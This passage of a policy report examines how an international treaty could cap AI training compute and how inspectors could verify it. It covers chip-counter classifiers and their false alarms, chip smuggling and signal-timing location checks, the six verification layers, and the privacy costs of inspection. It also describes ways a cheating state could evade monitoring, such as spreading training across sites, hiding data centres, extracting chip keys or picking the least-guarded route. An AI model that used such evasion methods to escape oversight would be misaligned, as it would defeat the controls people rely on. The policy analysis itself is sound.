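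To stop the limits from going out of date, the treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Governments would track researchers with the relevant skills, interview them, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies.

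The head of the technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This procedure is much faster than renegotiating a treaty, but either government could still restore a limit that the technical experts considered unsafe by vetoing the change.

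MIRI raises many of the objections in its own paper. It admits that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and that the limits are guesses. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many are freely available, so the treaty can only limit how much people improve them.

That limit may be too generous. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, post-training that used a tenth as much computation as pre-training improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would have. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth is 10²³ FLOP, which is exactly the treaty's limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the post-training, but they would need to recognise that it was likely to produce a dangerous model.

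The treaty also depends heavily on its research ban. Without it, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would eventually take less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which no approval is needed. This would happen in 8.4 years if the computation required fell by a factor of 3 each year, and in just over two years if it fell by a factor of 60. MIRI accepts that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. It expects intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but a few researchers with common hardware might develop a different approach to AI without attracting attention. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would be far less useful.

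Some critics would object to the ban on principle, since it restricts what scientists may study and publish. MIRI says such restrictions are normally a bad idea but argues that this one is unavoidable, because better methods can substitute for more computation. It also concedes that governments could abuse their power to track researchers and control chips, but it considers the present course worse, because it might leave a handful of people at a private company in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only people who already expect someone to build superintelligence soon.

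The treaty's rules on inference have become the most outdated. They let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, none obviously seemed able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding this kind of ability harder to rule out, and OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. A treaty signed now might therefore have to require monitoring of inference from the start, which MIRI considers much harder than monitoring training.

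### What would show how fast a threshold ages

The most direct evidence would come from training models of several sizes with older and newer methods, then comparing the computation each method needs to reach the same score. Researchers have done this only with very small models. Larger experiments could show whether the gains from newer methods depend on scale, and separate trials could measure the effects of better data and post-training. Epoch AI would also like to know how much progress slows when researchers have little computing power, which would help predict a cap's effects.

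Companies could provide better data with little extra work by reporting how much computation they used for each model, divided into pre-training, post-training and experiments. Scher had to leave out many leading models because no good public estimates of their computation existed. A regulator could require these figures, in confidence, from developers that already have to check whether they exceed a legal threshold.

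Researchers should also measure the gain for the abilities that a ban is meant to prevent. An average over tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge may not apply to breaking into computers. Testers could repeat the same hacking test every year and record the least training computation used for any model that passes. A threshold has to stay below that minimum, so an average over many developers would make the threshold look safer than it is.

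One forecast is already due. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index Scher chose, after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic who distrusted the method still predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a thirteenth as much. Checking these forecasts requires using the same version of the index, because its tests change over time.

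Even an accurate rate would not be enough to set a threshold. Regulators would also need to know how much computation the first dangerous model would take, and they cannot measure that before someone trains it. They would have to choose the initial margin by judgement, and better data could only help them decide how quickly to lower the threshold afterwards.

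## How many computers must be watched, and at what cost?

A compute threshold also determines how many computers inspectors have to monitor. They can ignore home computers if a dangerous model needs thousands of chips, but if someone could build or run one on a gaming PC, inspectors would have to monitor millions of people who have nothing to do with AI research.

### The smallest dangerous computer

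Baker and colleagues would monitor only work on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Inspectors checking smaller operations would have to intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and they would need more precise methods because a small violation is hard to tell from measurement error. The high limit also leaves governments less room to overreach. But it protects people only if nobody can do catastrophic harm with less computing power, and Baker and colleagues concede that running a leading model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

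MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a much lower limit, equal to 16 H100s. This assumes that smaller groups of chips will stay harmless for as long as the treaty holds back research into better methods.

Another reason for a low limit is that developers can divide a training run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Without a ban, developers would probably use a few big data centres because that is easier, but a state that wanted to break one would have good reason to spread the work out. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

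Russell's allowlist would cover every computer, which avoids guessing how little computing power dangerous AI needs. It would work only if nearly everyone gave up their old machines, which would still run any software. Exempting slow computers to avoid checking every spreadsheet would require that guess. Testing successive models instead would leave most computers unmonitored, but it would be enough only if every dangerous model came from a developer that submits its models for testing.

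Any limit on size will become outdated as chips get faster and training needs less computation. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely, and expect people to need other defences eventually. Monitoring would give people time to study the newest AI abilities and prepare for them before they spread.

Inspectors could also make some computers less useful for training, so that they need less monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's replies, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would then have to check the cables, but not what the chips were computing. The same paper suggests using strong security to keep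 a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. Inspectors would not need to look for copies elsewhere, but this would not work for models whose weights anyone can already download.

### Ten hidden runs among 10,000 workloads

Monitoring more computers also produces more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which reads the counters on a chip, recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose it checks 10,000 workloads, of which ten are hidden training runs and the rest involve no training:

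real alarms = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10
false alarms = 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

Only about one alarm in 32 is real, even though the classifier is correct about 97% of the time. Harmless workloads are so much more common than hidden runs that misclassifying a small share of them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A much smaller share of alarms would be real on home computers. If a country had 100 million of them and the classifier checked one workload on each, it would raise about three million false alarms. With the same ten hidden runs, roughly one alarm in 300,000 would be real.

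Inspectors can reduce the number by looking more than once. Rahman and Tajdari measured their rates on 30-second stretches of readings, and a workload that lasts a day contains 2,880 of these. If a single flagged stretch were enough for an alarm, almost every harmless workload would set one off before the day was over. Inspectors could instead wait until the classifier had flagged several stretches of the same workload. If its errors were independent, the results for the 10,000 workloads would be:

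| Stretches that the classifier must flag | Hidden runs found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 9.9 | 306 |
| Two out of two | 9.8 | 9 |
| Three out of three | 9.7 | 0.3 |

Three observations would almost eliminate false alarms and miss very few hidden runs if errors were independent, but they often are not. A harmless program that resembles training now will probably still resemble it in an hour. If a third of the 306 false alarms came from such programs and the rest from chance, three observations would remove nearly all the chance errors but leave the other 102. The overall rate of 3.06% does not show how common each kind of error is.

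The classifier labelled all of Kimpson's prompt reading as training, and more recordings of the same work would not have corrected it. A classifier can also repeatedly miss the work it is meant to detect. A second instrument helps if it makes its mistakes on different workloads. An investigation can also resolve a recurring false alarm, at least until the operator changes the program.

Inspectors can also change how suspicious a workload must look before it triggers an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a chip is training, and its user sets the probability that triggers an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to prefer fewer because it does not want to accuse paying customers.

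The burden of a false alarm depends on how inspectors respond. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory. Stronger measures include more intrusive monitoring, pausing the cluster and partial penalties. A regulator could send 306 requests for clarification without much trouble, but pausing 306 workloads would give operators a strong reason to oppose the whole system.

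### Chips that no monitor reaches

Inspectors cannot monitor a chip they do not know exists. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

If these were all H100s working together at the rate in the European Commission's example, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. They are presumably of several types and belong to many owners, but even 1% of them, working at the same rate, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two months.

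The estimate is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, who studied ways of locating chips at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains undiscovered. The total is twice the known amount if half is still hidden, but ten times as much if 90% is.

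Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of method for checking a chip's location, including video inspections and inventory software. They judged only two, inspector visits and signal timing, to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Signal timing measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, though a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

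The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing the signals. They still recommend visits for following up suspicious cases. The timing method depends on a secret key inside the chip, which proves that the reply comes from that chip and not from a computer imitating it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

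*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit does, instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, which could be almost anywhere. Chips bought before the tracking began are harder to account for, because inspectors would have to count them where they are now and depend on owners to declare them.

### Six sources of evidence

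Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could provide evidence of cheating if the others failed:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records that chips make of their own work | Many such features have proved insecure, and inspectors may distrust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
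| Physical sensors | Power draw and similar measurements | The results are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who decide to report a violation | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

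The layers have to cover several ways of cheating. An operator might misreport what its chips did, do extra work on a known cluster, or use a cluster that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will choose the least well-guarded option. If inspectors would detect 99% of violations in known data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching such a cheat is close to 30%.

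The first three layers mostly observe chips whose location inspectors know, but they can also make hidden chips less useful. Manufacturers could build chips that slow down unless someone regularly renews their licence, so a smuggled chip would soon lose most of its value. Older chips have no such lock, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors are cheaper and can be added to existing chips, but precise measurements might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Using one sensor per rack would cost less but leave more room for undeclared work.

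The other layers rely on people. Developers have publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the workers who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 287 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%.

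The real chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and monitor them. Automation may also reduce the number of people a project needs. To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reports and financial rewards. Inspectors could also question staff and check their answers for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

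Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to expose the other.

Satellite images and electricity records are weaker evidence, because many other industries use a lot of power, and a state could put a data centre underground or in a building that looks like an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, but think that even if a state hid a data centre from satellites, the work of hiding it could expose the state. For example, a state that built its data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of this, whose employees could report it.

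### What inspectors learn about lawful work

Monitoring may also reveal secrets unrelated to any violation. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below that size, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research.

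Cryptography can protect some of this information. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Baker and colleagues similarly want inspectors' computers to release very little, such as whether a test passed.

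This protects the contents of the work better than its pattern. As War on the Rocks explains, a series of reports with no technical details might still show how often a company runs experiments or its chips break down. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, or keep them until better AI systems can extract more from them. A rival could also use the counters on a chip to learn when a company is training. Inspected companies therefore need a way to check what inspectors collect and keep, and whom they show it to.

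In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explained why this problem is manageable for some technologies and not for others. They compared 24 military technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to reveal other secrets when the technology is used everywhere.

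The easiest weapons to control, such as long-range missiles in silos, are easy to recognise and have few uses. Warships are also easy to recognise, but ships in general have many uses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise the guns and armour from outside.

Nuclear enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accepted this partly because inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

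Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Countries have failed to agree on controls for almost all of these. Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s ran into trouble because many spacecraft could damage a satellite. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm this. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that inspections thorough enough to enforce a complete ban would reveal too much about other American space systems.

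A large AI cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, like a missile silo, but War on the Rocks points out that the same chips may do permitted research, run commercial products and analyse intelligence. A forbidden training run can also look much like a permitted one. AI is therefore uncomfortably close to the dead zone on both variables.

Governments could make limits on AI training easier to check and inspections less intrusive. A rule against all undeclared training above a certain size is easier to check than one against dangerous training, because inspectors do not need to know what the model is for. Moving the largest training runs into separate facilities would reduce what inspectors see of other work. Requiring an allowlist on every computer would instead expose more of that work, because computers are so widely used. If each country had to confirm that the other was enforcing the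 allowlist, its inspectors might need access to offices, factories and military bases.

Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines whether countries reach an agreement. Chemical plants exist throughout the civilian economy, yet governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. The chemical industry had pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets, and AI companies would probably make similar demands.

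### Three inspections or seven

Governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, even if better instruments can reduce it. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need on-site inspection. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

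Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. More inspections would give the Americans more confidence, but the Soviets saw them as opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

The same two numbers would matter for AI. Suppose inspectors have the 316 alarms from the earlier example, ten of them real, and no way to tell which are more suspicious. Inspecting three alarms at random would find at least one hidden run about 9% of the time, and inspecting seven would find one about 20% of the time. If repeated observation removed nearly all the false alarms, even one inspection would probably find a hidden run. A better monitor can therefore make a political compromise easier, but governments would still have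 to decide what chance of missing a violation to accept.

Better analysis can also make a compromise harder to reach. A War on the Rocks article warns that the AI improvements that help inspectors find violations also help them uncover unrelated secrets. A government may respond by giving inspectors less information, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

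Both governments must also want the agreement. War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would give each side warning of the other's large training runs without limiting them. That could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that expects its lead to become a permanent advantage has little reason to warn its rival.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, draws on earlier cooperation to consider what the two countries might be able to check. It examines how to turn general goals for AI into specific claims that another country can verify. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways for both countries to trust the research that produces verification tools.

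Shih and colleagues do not present a system that governments could install now. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, tests and discussions with officials and companies. Their immediate aim is to support dialogue before more capable AI makes stricter measures necessary. Joint research could at least show each government which uncertainties it would have to accept.

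### Permission to run a program

Some people would object to compulsory approval of software even if it worked perfectly. Today a student can write a program and run it a minute later without asking anyone. If computers ran only approved software, the student would need someone else's permission to run it. Doctorow's complaint about computers that enforce other people's rules on their owners would then apply to everyone, including the vast majority who never train an AI model.

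A government that can block dangerous AI systems can also block other programs, such as encrypted messaging, software that gets around censorship, or an opposition party's app. It might begin with a narrow list of forbidden uses and extend it later, when people no longer had computers that could run unapproved programs. Even an honest authority would make mistakes and delay useful work. Large companies could also afford the approval process more easily than a student could.

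Baker and colleagues warn of similar dangers even with their much narrower system, since verification without enough restraint could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. This is one reason they limit the system to large-scale computing.

Defenders of an allowlist can reply that people already accept such restrictions on medicines and aircraft, and that an uncontrolled AI system could do far more damage than either. Many people also use phones and games consoles that run only software the manufacturer has approved, though they can buy another computer if they dislike the rules. A compulsory system would take away that choice.

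Russell's proposal to replace licensing authorities with proofs would make it harder for officials to reject a program because of its author's politics. But a government could add a rule against strong encryption to the policy that programs must satisfy, and the computers would enforce that rule as reliably as the others.

Other safeguards could limit what any one authority can do. For chips that need a licence to keep working, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Alternatively, the owner's side could issue the licences while inspectors only observed. Governments could apply similar rules to software approval, publish the reasons for every refusal and let people appeal to a court. These measures would help least in countries where courts and rival parties do not already restrain the government, which is where people have most reason to fear it.

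The strength of the objection also depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. As long as serious danger requires thousands of chips, a government can monitor a few hundred companies and leave everyone else alone, so an allowlist on home computers is hard to justify. If a home computer could run a system capable of killing millions of people, the case for checking its software would be much stronger. But before asking everyone to give up control of their computers, supporters of an allowlist would have to show that the danger was real, which would require evidence about systems that may not exist yet.
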